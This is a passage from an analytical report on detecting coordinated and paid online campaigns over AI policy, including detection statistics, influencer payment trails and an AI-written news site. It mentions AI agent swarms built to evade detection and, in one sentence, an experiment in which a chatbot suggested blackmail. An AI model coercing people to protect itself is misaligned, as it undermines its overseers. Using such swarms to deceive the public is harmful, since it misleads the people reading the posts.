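Percentage thresholds are risky because an investigator who keeps the strongest 1 percent of links will be left with some linked accounts even if nobody in the data has ever coordinated. Mannocci and colleagues report that researchers typically choose thresholds arbitrarily, and that no standard value would suit every dataset.

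The last step, reading the posts, matters because very different groups can look alike on the graph. In tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections, Pacheco and colleagues linked accounts that had posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. The largest cluster on one day contained 404 accounts that had tweeted through an app called Backfire Trump, which sent President Trump a message whenever somebody died from gun violence. The same search found a pair of accounts promoting an online casino and another pair sharing an animal welfare group's list of endorsed candidates. All three clusters were probably coordinated in some sense.

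### How much overlap happens by chance

Suppose 1,000 accounts each share 20 links, picked at random from 1,000 equally popular ones. Any two of them will have 0.4 links in common on average. The probability that they have exactly k in common is

P(k) = C(20, k) × C(980, 20 − k) ÷ C(1000, 20)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up the results for five or more gives about 2.4 in 100,000, which sounds like strong evidence against any pair that overlaps so much. But 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs, so about 12 pairs will do so by chance.

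| Links in common | Probability for one pair | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 6.3 in 1,000 | 3,100 |
| 4 or more | 4.6 in 10,000 | 230 |
| 5 or more | 2.4 in 100,000 | 12 |
| 6 or more | 9.3 in 10 million | 0.5 |
| 7 or more | 2.7 in 100 million | 0.01 |

An investigator who set the threshold at three would draw a dense network of people who had nothing to do with each other.

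Real links also differ in popularity. Suppose half of what each account shares comes from the same 50 popular links, and the other half from the remaining 950. The probability that two accounts have five or more links in common rises to about 2.7%, so about 13,500 pairs would do so instead of 12.

Shared interests have a similar effect. If the accounts fall into five groups of 200, and each group picks only from its own 200 links, about 3,400 pairs will have five or more links in common, even though every link is equally popular overall. All of those pairs are within a group, so a map of them would show five clusters even if no accounts had coordinated.

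A null model estimates how much similarity between accounts would arise by chance or from shared interests, without coordination. Investigators can build one by shuffling the data, using software that randomly swaps links between accounts while preserving how many links each account shared and how many accounts shared each link. After thousands of shuffles, they can see how often a pair of accounts overlaps as much as it did in the real data. To allow for shared interests, the software can swap links only among accounts that follow similar topics.

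The analyst has to judge how finely to divide the topics. If the groups are too broad, ordinary enthusiasts will look coordinated. If they are too narrow, a campaign's accounts may end up in a group of their own, and the null model will treat their similarity as normal.

Pacheco and colleagues left comparison with shuffled data for future work. Some later studies keep only the links that pass a statistical test, but Mannocci and colleagues conclude that the field still lacks well-defined null models. Without such a model, a published map of "coordinated" accounts may mostly show people who read the same websites.

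### The South Korean accounts

Researchers seldom learn whether a cluster they found was a campaign. South Korea's 2012 presidential election is an exception. Agents of the National Intelligence Service posed as ordinary citizens on Twitter to support the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye. Prosecutors found lists of the accounts in the agents' emails, and the court records include 1,008 names used by 716 accounts.

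Keller and colleagues looked for these accounts in an archive of about 10 percent of all tweets and found 702. The accounts were busiest during office hours, quieter at weekends, and nearly stopped tweeting after an opposition politician exposed one of the agents eight days before the election. About 45,000 of their roughly 100,000 original tweets repeated a text that another of the agents' accounts had posted, and more than half of the matches appeared in the same second.

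Keller and colleagues attribute the copying to the agents' incentives. Each agent ran many accounts and reported figures such as the number of tweets to a superior, who could easily count posts but would have needed much longer to check whether each account seemed like a real person. The agents therefore had little reason to write original posts. Genuine supporters don't have this incentive to copy, because they post out of interest in the cause and not for pay.

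The study then searched the archive for other accounts that had posted identical text within a minute of each other more than once, and found a network of 2,001 accounts. The largest cluster had 730 accounts, 68 of them on the court's list, and the next had 67, all on the list. The remaining clusters were mostly bots posting about unrelated subjects, or people posting stock phrases such as requests for new followers. Without the court's list, an investigator would have had to read the posts to tell these clusters apart from the campaign.

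Keller and colleagues treated the other 662 accounts in the largest cluster as suspects. Two more tests based on retweets brought the total to 834, although the paper's introduction gives 921. The suspects posted mostly during office hours, and fewer than 10 percent of them were still active when the researchers checked later, compared with 40 percent of a random sample. This is good evidence that most of the suspects weren't ordinary users, but weaker evidence that they worked for the intelligence service, because commercial spam accounts tend to disappear too.

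The court's list also helped measure the campaign's reach. About 40 percent of the retweets of the known accounts' posts came from other known accounts, so a simple count of retweets would have considerably overstated the campaign's popularity.

### Accuracy on other campaigns

In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022) applied the same tests to campaigns that Twitter had exposed. In campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets, the tests found an average of 74 percent of the accounts. In the Russian campaign aimed at the United States, the tests found more than 80 percent of the accounts and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of a comparison group of US users who tweeted about as often.

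The researchers also tested a genuine campaign, in which Germans posted under a shared hashtag to encourage vaccination against COVID-19. Some participants had openly coordinated, but their accounts matched each other about as rarely as those of random users. This suggests that the method is unlikely to flag activists who write their own posts, but it is weaker evidence about activists who all paste the same text.

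These figures may overstate how well the method works. Twitter didn't reveal how it had found the campaigns, and if it had looked for copied posts, a test for copied posts would do well. Schoch and colleagues acknowledge this and included the South Korean accounts partly because prosecutors had identified them from emails.

Even a test with a 1 percent false positive rate can flag mostly innocent accounts. Suppose 100,000 accounts discuss a bill on AI, and a hidden campaign runs 500 of them. A test that catches 80 percent of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would flag 400 campaign accounts and 995 innocent ones. The actual false positive rate would probably be higher, because each account could match far more others by chance than in the researchers' smaller sample.

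Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, ran a harder test. They trained software to distinguish ten state-backed campaigns from four legitimate groups: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academics and random users. They measured its recall, the share of campaign activity it caught, and its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. A single score combines the two:

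F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The software scored 0.98 on new activity by campaigns it had already seen. Its best score on unfamiliar campaigns was 0.71, where it caught 88 percent of the campaign activity but 40 percent of its alarms were false. Campaigns made up a quarter of the cases in that test. When they made up a tenth, which is closer to real conditions, more than 70 percent of the alarms from the same weekly data were false.

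Some of the false alarms came from members of Congress reacting to the 2019 State of the Union address and members of the UK Parliament marking Remembrance Sunday. Schoch and colleagues object that politicians are a poor comparison group because their staff often run their accounts, whereas astroturfing campaigns imitate ordinary citizens. That objection is fair for campaigns like the South Korean one, but arguments over AI policy involve many legislators, trade associations and advocacy groups with professional staff. An investigator who used such software on their accounts should expect similar false alarms.

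### Hamilton 68

The best-known dispute over false positives concerns Hamilton 68, a public dashboard launched in August 2017 by the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank. The dashboard showed the hashtags and links that about 600 Twitter accounts were promoting, and its creators presented it as a way to track Russian influence operations. They kept the list of accounts secret. Journalists often reported the results as the work of "Russian bots".

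In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published internal Twitter emails about the dashboard. Twitter's staff had reconstructed the dashboard's list of accounts and concluded that many belonged to real people, including right-leaning Americans. According to Taibbi, only 36 of the 644 accounts had been registered in Russia. The Alliance replied that it had never claimed that every account was a bot or under Russian control. It said that the list had always included people who spread Russian themes on their own initiative, and that journalists had ignored its explanations.

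The country of registration doesn't show whether Russian operators run an account, because they can register accounts elsewhere. The Alliance is also right that its published method was more careful than much of the coverage. But a method that selects accounts for sharing the same material as Russian sources will inevitably include people who agree with that material. The Alliance encouraged the misreading by presenting these accounts as a way to observe Russian operations. Because it kept the list secret, outsiders couldn't check how many such people were on it.

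A similar dashboard for AI policy would have the same problem. If it tracked accounts that often shared articles from AI safety groups or from Build American AI, most of those accounts might belong to people with strong opinions and no connection to either camp's donors.

### AI-written text and swarms of agents

The South Korean agents were easy to catch because they copied and pasted their posts. AI makes copying unnecessary. *Puppets or partners?* describes systems in which an organiser issues one instruction and an AI model turns it into thousands of different posts, each written to suit the background and style of the real supporter who will publish it. According to reporting cited in the study, one such platform, LogiVote, has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Checks for fake profiles don't help either, because the accounts belong to real people with friends and long histories.

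A campaign can also use AI agents instead of people. *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes swarms of agents that keep stable identities for long periods and write in different voices while pursuing a common goal. Each account may look ordinary, so coordination is more likely to show in how the accounts divide up the work, change tactics after a setback, or pass a story from one source to another over several weeks.

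Investigators can still look for things a campaign needs its accounts to do, such as sharing a particular link or replying to a particular legislator. In 2020, Pacheco and colleagues matched hashtags instead of text because they expected campaigns to use AI to paraphrase their posts. However, AI can vary hashtags too, and genuine supporters of a cause also share its links and write to the same legislators. These signals are therefore much weaker evidence of coordination than identical text posted in the same second.

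It is hard to say how well detectors work now. The accuracy figures from Schoch and colleagues cover campaigns that Twitter had exposed by February 2021, before AI-written posts were common, and the 2026 research doesn't provide newer figures. Olejnik and colleagues simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and traced how posts reached simulated readers, but they were testing the simulator and didn't measure whether a detector could find the campaigns. In their 2026 update, Mannocci and colleagues say that the effect of generative AI on online coordination is still unknown and that researchers have only begun to test detection methods on simulated AI agents. The evidence doesn't support using the 74 percent figure as the detection rate for current campaigns or claiming that detection no longer works.

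### Access to platform data

Researchers have also lost access to much of the data these methods need. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Mannocci and colleagues expect the shortage to get worse. Most of the studies they reviewed examined Twitter, so researchers know much less about other platforms, or about campaigns that organise on one platform and post on another.

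Partial data can hide most of a campaign's coordination. A random 10 percent sample of tweets will contain only about 1 percent of matching pairs of tweets. Two accounts that copied each other 100 times would show one match on average, and Keller and colleagues ignored pairs of accounts with only one match. The campaign they studied was visible partly because its agents copied so much.

Anyone who expects a fight over an AI bill should start collecting posts before an accusation appears, because platforms often delete accounts and people running a campaign may delete their own once somebody exposes it. Keller and colleagues could study the 2012 campaign only because a research group at the University of Wisconsin had been saving tweets at the time.

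The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to the EU. *Puppets or partners?* recommends similar rights elsewhere. The EU law would probably be little help to a journalist investigating posts about a state AI bill in the US.

### Fans, activists and hired accounts

Weber and Neumann (2021), in *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media*, look for accounts that do ordinary things to an unusual degree. Finding such accounts can reveal little about their motives. They give the example of dozens of Twitter users who, after the 2020 US presidential election, posted nearly the same story about divorcing a partner who had voted for Joe Biden and moving away. The accounts weren't automated. The posts may have been an attempt to undermine trust in the election, or people may have been repeating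 a joke.

Genuine groups can also be better organised than hired ones. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok arranged to reserve places at a Trump rally in Tulsa that they didn't plan to attend. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against such a campaign, because it used no fake accounts and didn't try to mislead Facebook's users. Mannocci and colleagues found no research focused on coordination that was genuine, spontaneous and harmless, so there is little evidence of how often detectors mistake it for something worse.

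Suppose 300 shop owners who use software from Halden, the hypothetical hiring company, agree in an open online group to post a link to Halden's report at noon. Now suppose Halden's agency posts the same link at noon from accounts for 300 shop owners it invented. The two groups could produce identical similarity networks. To tell them apart, an investigator could look for a public call to action, contact a random sample of the account holders, or check whether their shops exist.

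Finding that the accounts are fake still wouldn't show that Halden was responsible. Identifying a sponsor requires evidence from outside the network, such as a payment-tracking link. No analysis based only on matching posts can identify a sponsor, and that includes an analysis of 10,000 tweets posted after a resignation in September 2026.

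## Tracing paid influencers and sponsored articles

Paid posts can leave evidence of a sponsor that posts that merely match each other lack, because someone has to calculate each poster's pay. A sponsor typically hires a marketing agency, which writes a brief describing the message and offers it to creators with a following on X, TikTok, Instagram or YouTube. The agency pays them a fixed fee per post, or an amount for each click or sign-up the post brings in.

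Influencers' pay varies widely. In 2023 Influenceable, a company that recruits young conservatives to promote political causes and films, offered $50 for sharing a single post (The Texas Tribune, 2023). In 2026 an agency offered $5,000 per video on behalf of Build American AI. Some creators work for nothing. Riedl, Lukito and Woolley, who interviewed 18 people with knowledge of such campaigns, count both paid and unpaid creators as political influencers. Evidence that a creator followed a brief therefore does not by itself show that the creator was paid.

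### What creators have to disclose

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, tells influencers to "make it obvious" when they have a financial, employment, personal or family connection with a brand. If Halden, the hypothetical hiring-software company, pays a creator $500 to praise its software, the creator should disclose the payment. The advice probably doesn't apply if Halden instead pays the creator to attack the audit bill without mentioning the software, because the creator isn't promoting a product.

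Election law leaves much of this gap open. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told The Texas Tribune that the rules were designed for campaigns that buy newspaper space or television time. Paying an influencer to talk about a candidate doesn't fit those definitions, and a paid post that discusses a bill without mentioning a candidate fits them even less. Texas began requiring disclosure of paid political posts in 2024, but most campaigns about AI policy concern federal bills or other states.

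Both parties' supporters have used the gap. Fang's *Is Your Favorite Influencer's Opinion Bought and Sold?* describes a covert effort by Democratic donors, involving more than 500 creators, to support Kamala Harris for president. Creators also often ignore the disclosure rules for product promotions. Indicator identified dozens of accounts praising an AI study app called Jenni, and none of the videos it reviewed disclosed the paid relationship. A missing label is therefore very weak evidence that a post was unpaid.

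### Urban Legend's links

The most detailed evidence about paid posts on AI policy concerns the marketing company Urban Legend. Two former Trump administration staffers founded it in 2020, according to INDY Week. On November 16, 2026, Model Republic reported that, over more than a year, more than 80 influencers on X had "likely been paid" to share links to mostly pro-industry articles about AI. It found at least two dozen AI campaigns among more than 8,000 posts that used the same kind of tracking link. Most of the AI articles either attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke" or supported the Trump administration's position on chips and China, including sales by Nvidia. Only three favoured caution about AI.

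One of these links works as follows:

1. An influencer posts a short link made with Bitly, a common link-shortening service.
2. A reader who clicks on it goes first to an intermediate address, mycreator.studio. The link carries a code for the influencer and the campaign, so whoever runs the address can credit the click to the right person.
3. The browser moves on almost instantly to the article. In many cases the article's address now ends with a tag giving "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

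Websites routinely count their own visitors. Here a middleman does the counting, and most readers will never notice it.

Model Republic tied the intermediate address to Urban Legend for two main reasons. First, WIRED identified exc.to in 2022 as another domain that Urban Legend used in its campaigns. Links from that domain were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021, including those of a creator who told WIRED they had a contract with the company. Second, many of the links are tagged with Urban Legend as the source, and none is tagged only with another source. These reasons are largely independent, and it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for both.

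The evidence that Urban Legend pays for clicks is also good. An archived copy of its web software from December 2023 contains an agreement in which the company promises creators fees for "Conversions", meaning clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the tracked links also posted an invitation to become a paid influencer, with a referral link to Urban Legend's website.

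But the links don't prove that every poster received money. Someone could have copied a link from another account, and a creator whose followers never clicked might have earned nothing. An investigator could rule out copying by checking whether each account consistently used its own code. Only payment records would show what Urban Legend paid.

### Who the clients were

The links are even weaker evidence of who hired Urban Legend. Model Republic counted each promoted web page as a separate campaign, so the two dozen campaigns could have come from two dozen clients or only a few. The company also works for clients with conflicting aims, which may explain the three cautious articles.

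The best evidence about a client is a post that named Build American AI and that its author labelled as an ad, but this is good evidence for only one campaign. The connection to Innovation Council Action is weaker because it rests partly on campaigns that promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the group's senior policy adviser. The group could have paid for those posts, but so could anyone else who wanted more people to read the articles.

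Several campaigns clearly matched Nvidia's interests, promoting its letter on open-weights AI (models that anyone can download), an interview with its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and its chip sales to China. They also matched the interests of Nvidia's investors and of the Trump administration, which had approved the sales. Urban Legend declined to comment.

Some of the articles were probably paid for as well:

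- Trending Politics had filed four of its five promoted articles as "Sponsored" or "Sponsored Plus".
- Lyceum, a site launched in June 2026, published policy editorials without a byline. Every one from its first two months was part of an Urban Legend campaign.
- Upward News sells "native editorial advertisements", which look like ordinary articles. Urban Legend created its first link to an unsigned article there praising Nvidia's chip sales within two and a half hours of publication.

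None of the three sites replied to Model Republic. The Trending Politics labels disclose a payment but not who made it, and someone who reads only the influencer's post won't see them. The speed of the Upward News link suggests that Urban Legend knew the article was coming, although a quick employee could have found it that day.

Some of the coverage was less careful than the investigation. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) includes "allegedly" in its summary but not in its headline. *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* (Udinmwen, 2026) omits Model Republic's "likely" and applies the figure of over 80 influencers to Nvidia's chip exports alone, although that figure covers all the AI campaigns, including those about "woke" chatbots. It also gives the campaign's reach as 14 million followers, which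 is a poor measure of its audience because many people follow several of these accounts and most won't see any particular post.

### A pitch to the wrong journalist

The evidence about Build American AI's campaign is much more direct, because its agency, SM4, tried to recruit Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics. Lorenz wrote about the offer in WIRED in May 2026. According to the newsletter Obsolete, agencies offered deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's progress in AI as a threat. An SM4 staffer said the goal was to subtly shift public debate.

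The brief included sample scripts, and *The Influence Machine* quotes the end of one: "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" *The Influence Machine* also reports that the agency wanted lifestyle and family creators with left-leaning audiences, and that the funding was not disclosed. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists jobs, data privacy and national security among the suggested themes.

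A pitch like this shows the sponsor, the pay offered and the intended message, none of which the Urban Legend links usually show. But a pitch is only an offer, so it doesn't establish how many creators accepted, whether they used the scripts or how many people watched.

Critics have overstated OpenAI's and Palantir's role in the campaign. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) calls both companies funders, but the known donors are people associated with them. OpenAI denies funding the network, although Obsolete reports that Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, called OpenAI a funder in a text message to a reporter.

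Obsolete also describes an allegation more serious than paying a real person to recite a script. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston connected Build American AI to two X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". The second posted violent messages in the voice of someone afraid of AI. If Build American AI was responsible for that account, it was inventing an extremist opponent.

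### Influenceable and the same familiar names

When investigators have no pitch or tracking link, they often point out that the same influencers repeatedly appear. This can be a useful lead, but it is much weaker evidence than either of those.

The evidence about Influenceable's earlier work is stronger. In 2023 a conservative website published screenshots in which the company offered $50 for sharing a post by Ken Paxton, the impeached attorney general of Texas, by July 26. An influencer who had attended an Influenceable event shared that post on July 26. A political committee supporting Paxton had also paid $18,000 to a company with almost the same name, "Influencable LLC". The Texas Tribune read four influencers' posts going back to January 2021 and found that most had rarely, if ever, mentioned Paxton or Texas politics before May 2023. Their sudden interest would be weak evidence by itself,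 but it fits well with the offer and the payment.

In *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, Model Republic suspects Influenceable of a similar campaign in January 2026. Within little more than a day, about a dozen conservative accounts attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced chips to US adversaries. Two of them typed "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I, and two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". These details are good evidence that some of the accounts copied from a common text. Other similarities, such as eight accounts writing about winning or losing the "AI race", are weak evidence because many people who have never received a brief also write about it.

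Shared text does not prove that the posters were paid. Model Republic acknowledges that like-minded people may have shared talking points, and that it doesn't know whether Influenceable was involved. Laura Loomer, one of the posters, has strongly denied taking money for posts. Neither Influenceable nor Nvidia responded to a request for comment. Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations* nonetheless suggests that "K Street policy and lobbying firms" were behind the posts, though Model Republic had not identified any lobbying firm.

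A month later, Johnston reported a second case in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign*. Five conservative accounts published seven similar posts against HB 1007, a Florida bill on data centres, before a committee vote. Four of the five had promoted *Sound of Freedom*, a 2023 film that Influenceable helped to market.

How much that overlap counts depends on how many other conservative influencers promoted the film. If half of them did, the chance that at least four out of five randomly chosen accounts would have done so is

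5 × 0.5⁴ × 0.5 + 0.5⁵ = 0.19

or about one in five. If only a fifth of them did, the chance falls to about 0.7 percent. An investigator could find the true share by checking a sample of similar accounts that didn't post about the bill. Johnston gives no such comparison, and the film was a hit with conservatives.

The two AI cases also overlap less than Johnston's account implies. Only one of the quoted accounts, Ryan Fournier's, attacked both bills. Johnston finds it notable that each burst of posts lasted "exactly" 27 hours, but by the times he lists, they lasted about 27 hours 26 minutes and 27 hours 10 minutes. Nobody had predicted a 27-hour campaign, so the match means very little. Two of the Florida posts begin "Absolutely spot on" and "Dead right", which suggests their writers were responding to someone else's post. That would partly explain why they sound alike.

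The most incriminating detail is that Gentry Gevers, who attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act, was a recruiter for Influenceable. Johnston still calls the evidence "not a smoking gun", because influencers often work with several firms and sometimes post without pay. Two other accounts in the January group had disclosed that they were paid to promote a different film. They disclosed no payment for their AI posts, perhaps because nobody paid them for those posts or because the rules for advertising a film don't cover attacks on a bill.

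### Acutus, a news site written by AI

Signs that AI wrote an article don't show who paid for it. The Wire by Acutus, an anonymous news site, is an example. In April 2026 one of its reporters, "Michael Chen", asked Nathan Calvin of Encode for an interview but would accept only written answers. PauseAI had received a request from the site in February.

For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through Pangram, an AI text detector. It classified 69 percent as entirely AI-generated, 28 percent as partly AI-generated and three articles as human-written. Detectors can be wrong, but the site had also left much of its internal software in public view, including a "Generate Story Draft" button, fields for an "AI interviewer" and records of an automated review. The automated reviewer had marked 42 of the articles as needing revision. On a typical article,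 somebody dealt with all of its objections in 44 seconds and published 10 seconds later. Because of these records, the conclusion that AI wrote most of the site hardly depends on the detector.

The evidence about who ran Acutus is circumstantial. Johnston found only four posts on X linking to the site, and Patrick Hynes, president of Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Several articles favoured Novus clients, and one quoted Hynes without mentioning any connection. Novus lists Targeted Victory as a client, and a co-founder of Targeted Victory helps run Leading the Future.

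To conclude from this that OpenAI was behind Acutus, a reader has to accept that:

- Novus ran the site;
- Targeted Victory ordered the articles about AI;
- it ordered them for Leading the Future;
- Leading the Future knew about them; and
- OpenAI paid for or directed Leading the Future's work.

If each of the five steps were 80 percent likely given the ones before it, the whole chain would be about 33 percent likely (0.8⁵). Only about 15 percent of the articles were about AI. Many of the rest favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency firms or Republican Senate candidates, as one would expect from a public relations firm with many clients.

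Leading the Future partly confirmed the story, replying that a third-party vendor appeared to have used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the vendor's contract. This makes it very likely that one of its contractors used Acutus, which Johnston had only inferred. The reply is not evidence that Leading the Future ordered the articles, and it does not strengthen the link to OpenAI.

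Futurism fairly called Acutus's links to OpenAI "circumstantial yet eyebrow-raising". PauseAI went further, writing that the ownership trail "appears to lead back to OpenAI". A few months later, Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) called the site "backed by massive companies". It also reported that the site had attracted almost no readers and had published nothing new since the exposé.

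### Creators funded by AI safety groups

AI safety groups pay creators too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes three of the main programmes, and *The Frame Fellowship* lists one programme's benefits. The table compares these programmes with Build American AI's offer and the Tarbell Center's support for journalists. The Tarbell figures come from The Dossier.

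| Funder | What it offers | What it asks for | What the audience can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build American AI | $5,000 per TikTok video | Warnings about Chinese AI, with sample scripts | Nothing from the video, by WIRED's account |
| ControlAI, a British nonprofit | Sponsorship of YouTube videos | Videos about the dangers of AI | The sponsor's name, at least on the best-known video |
| Future of Life Institute | A planned $100,000 a month across all creators | Content explaining AI and its risks | That the programme exists |
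| Frame Fellowship | Flights, housing, a stipend and production costs | 60 percent of posts during the fellowship on AI's effects on society | Who the fellows are, from a public announcement |
| Tarbell Center | More than $7,600 per article on average, up to $20,000; fellows' salaries | Reporting on AI | Tarbell's name, in a line at the end of the article |

Videos that ControlAI sponsored have drawn far more views than those on its own channel, which received just over 8,000 in 2025 and 2026 combined. A sponsored episode of SciShow, Hank Green's popular science programme, drew 1.8 million views, and another sponsored video drew 1.6 million. A critic's reply, *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, names ControlAI as the episode's sponsor, so at least one viewer could tell who had paid. The critic calls the episode industry propaganda that distracts from present harms such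 as disinformation.

In a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Green said he wants to show his viewers a variety of views on AI, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his channel, including some with critics of AI companies' hype. He added that he leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". A sponsor that controlled his opinions probably wouldn't want him to say that, but the sponsor may still have influenced what the episode covered.

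Disclosure is less clear for the other two programmes. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects. Its call for applicants, posted on Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Digital Media Accelerator*, is for creators who already have a following and want to raise awareness of AI risk. *Meet the Fellows* introduces the people in Frame's second group, which ran from September to November 2026. But someone who sees a single TikTok video is unlikely to look up either programme. A public list of fellows doesn't excuse an unlabelled video, just as OpenAI's campaign filing in California did not excuse the emails that left out its name. Under the FTC's standard for brands, free housing and a stipend are a financial connection, as is a fee per post.

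The safety programmes seem to give creators more freedom than Build American AI did. Frame's 60 percent rule sets the subject of videos but not the opinions in them, and videos about automation at work count towards the 60 percent. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts about AI mainly in connection with jobs. Frame also looks for "past AI safety engagement" when it selects fellows, so many of them probably held similar views before it paid for anything.

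However, Frame's organisers may be moving closer to ordinary marketing. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* reports that the first 11 fellows produced over 260 pieces of content. It also advertises a new "Amplifier" track, which places fellows with safety groups to amplify the groups' messages. Mox, one of the organisations behind Frame, estimated that each dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewers' time, and called this "attention arbitrage". If fellows start posting a group's messages without naming the group, the arrangement will look much more like SM4's.

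Even creators without sponsors have an incentive to make alarming videos, because alarm can attract views. Drew Spartz, who runs an AI safety channel, told Frame's fellows that his video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested blackmail initially flopped. It reached 10 million views after he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, based on a detail in Anthropic's paper.

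### Reporters funded by Tarbell

Tarbell is harder to compare with an influencer agency because an independent newsroom edits and publishes its fellows' work. Fellows can spend up to two years at outlets such as NBC News, Bloomberg and The Guardian. The Dossier reports that Tarbell says its staff never see a story before publication.

Some evidence supports the Dossier's suspicion that Tarbell steers coverage through its choice of grants. Tarbell's staff make the final decision when judges disagree about an application, and Tarbell uses its website to steer applicants towards subjects such as "dangerous capabilities" and companies' safety pledges. This is still far less control than dictating what journalists write, and an editor can reject a story that is poorly supported.

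The Dossier's complaint about hidden funding also applies to the promotion of some articles by its own writer, Schachtel. Influencers promoted them through Urban Legend's links, mostly without any label. There is no public evidence that he paid for those posts or knew about them.

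## Testing whether funding or campaigning changed anything

Even when investigators can prove that a sponsor paid for a message, the money may have made no difference. The recipient might have said the same thing anyway, legislators might have passed the same law, and voters might have held the same opinions. To test for an effect, investigators have to estimate what would have happened without the campaign, which they can't learn from filings.

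### Whether grants change what nonprofits say

In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) tested whether large US companies influence the nonprofits they fund. The researchers matched grants from corporate foundations with comments on proposed federal rules between 2003 and 2016. The sample covers 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits.

Simply counting how often donors and grantees comment on the same rules would mislead. A drug company tends to fund health charities, and both tend to comment on health rules. The researchers therefore compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself in other years:

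C = βD + pair effect + year effect + error

C is 1 if the company and the nonprofit commented on the same rule that year and 0 if they didn't. D is 1 if the company gave the nonprofit money that year or the year before. The pair effect controls for anything about the two that stays the same over time, such as a shared industry, and the year effect controls for changes that affect everyone. β is the increase in the chance that both comment on the same rule after a donation.

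In an average year, 0.175 percent of pairs of a company and a nonprofit commented on the same rule. A recent donation raised that by 0.133 percentage points, or 76 percent. In the strictest version of the test, donations made the year after the comments were not associated with commenting on the same rule, which suggests that companies weren't simply rewarding nonprofits for comments they had already made.

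Without the pair effect, the difference was 0.727 points, more than five times as large as with it. Simply counting how often grantees side with their donors will therefore greatly overstate the effect of a new grant. But including the pair effect can understate funding's influence, because it also absorbs any influence from steady funding year after year.

The study provides weaker evidence that donations change what a nonprofit says than that they affect whether it comments at all. After a donation, the nonprofit's and the company's comments were more similar in wording by 6.1 percent of a standard deviation. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly −1 to 13 percent, so the true effect could be zero. The researchers also scored each comment's tone by its negative words, and donations did not measurably bring the nonprofit's tone closer to the company's.

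Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations and can't rule out either. Nonprofits may be selling their comments, or companies may be giving money to nonprofits that already agree with them just when a rule comes up. In both cases, a regulator who doesn't know about the grant may wrongly treat the nonprofit as independent of the company.

Individual cases can be clearer. In 2014 Florida Power and Light doubled its donations to the Florida branch of the NAACP. The branch filed comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying materials, and its director later acknowledged that it had to support the utilities' position if it wanted the money. But people usually find such cases by looking for scandals, so the cases don't show how common the practice is. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* that 6.3 percent of large companies' charitable giving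 may be politically motivated, which is 2.5 times what the companies give each year through their political action committees.

### What an AI study would need

A similar study of AI policy would need the dates of grants and statements recipients made before and after them. It would also need comparable statements from groups that applied and were refused. Coefficient Giving's published grants supply some of this data for AI safety groups. The industry data would lack direct gifts from companies and executives, as the data in *Hall of Mirrors* did.

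AI policy also offers far less data. Even in a large consultation like the one on the AI Action Plan, a group that commented only once can't be compared over time. The wording estimate in *Hall of Mirrors* used about 71,000 pairs of comments. With a hundredth as many, the margin of error would be about ten times as wide, and researchers could reliably detect only changes of about 0.7 standard deviations or larger, more than ten times the effect in that study.

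To test whether funding changes a group's positions, researchers could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two sets should be much alike. Coders who don't know who funds each applicant would record its positions, such as whether it supports preemption. Funders have the application scores this comparison requires, but they rarely publish them.

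### Whether a campaign changed a law

Researchers use three main methods to judge whether lobbying changed a law.

The most direct test is to compare a lobbyist's text with the final law or rule. A long, unusual passage that appears in both is strong evidence that the lobbyist's wording was adopted, unless both copied it from somewhere else. Bertrand and colleagues used a looser test, comparing companies' comments on proposed rules with agencies' published discussions of those rules. When a company's recent grantee had also commented on a rule, the agency's discussion was closer to the company's comment by about 16 percent of a standard deviation. Among agencies that regularly name commenters, the discussion also cited the company about a third more often. These results are better evidence that agencies paid attention to the companies than that they did what the companies wanted, because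 an agency may discuss an argument at length in order to reject it. The researchers did not compare the comments with the rules themselves, where changing one word can be important.

Another method is to score how far the outcome moved towards what each group wanted:

score = distance from the first draft to the group's wish − distance from the final law to the group's wish

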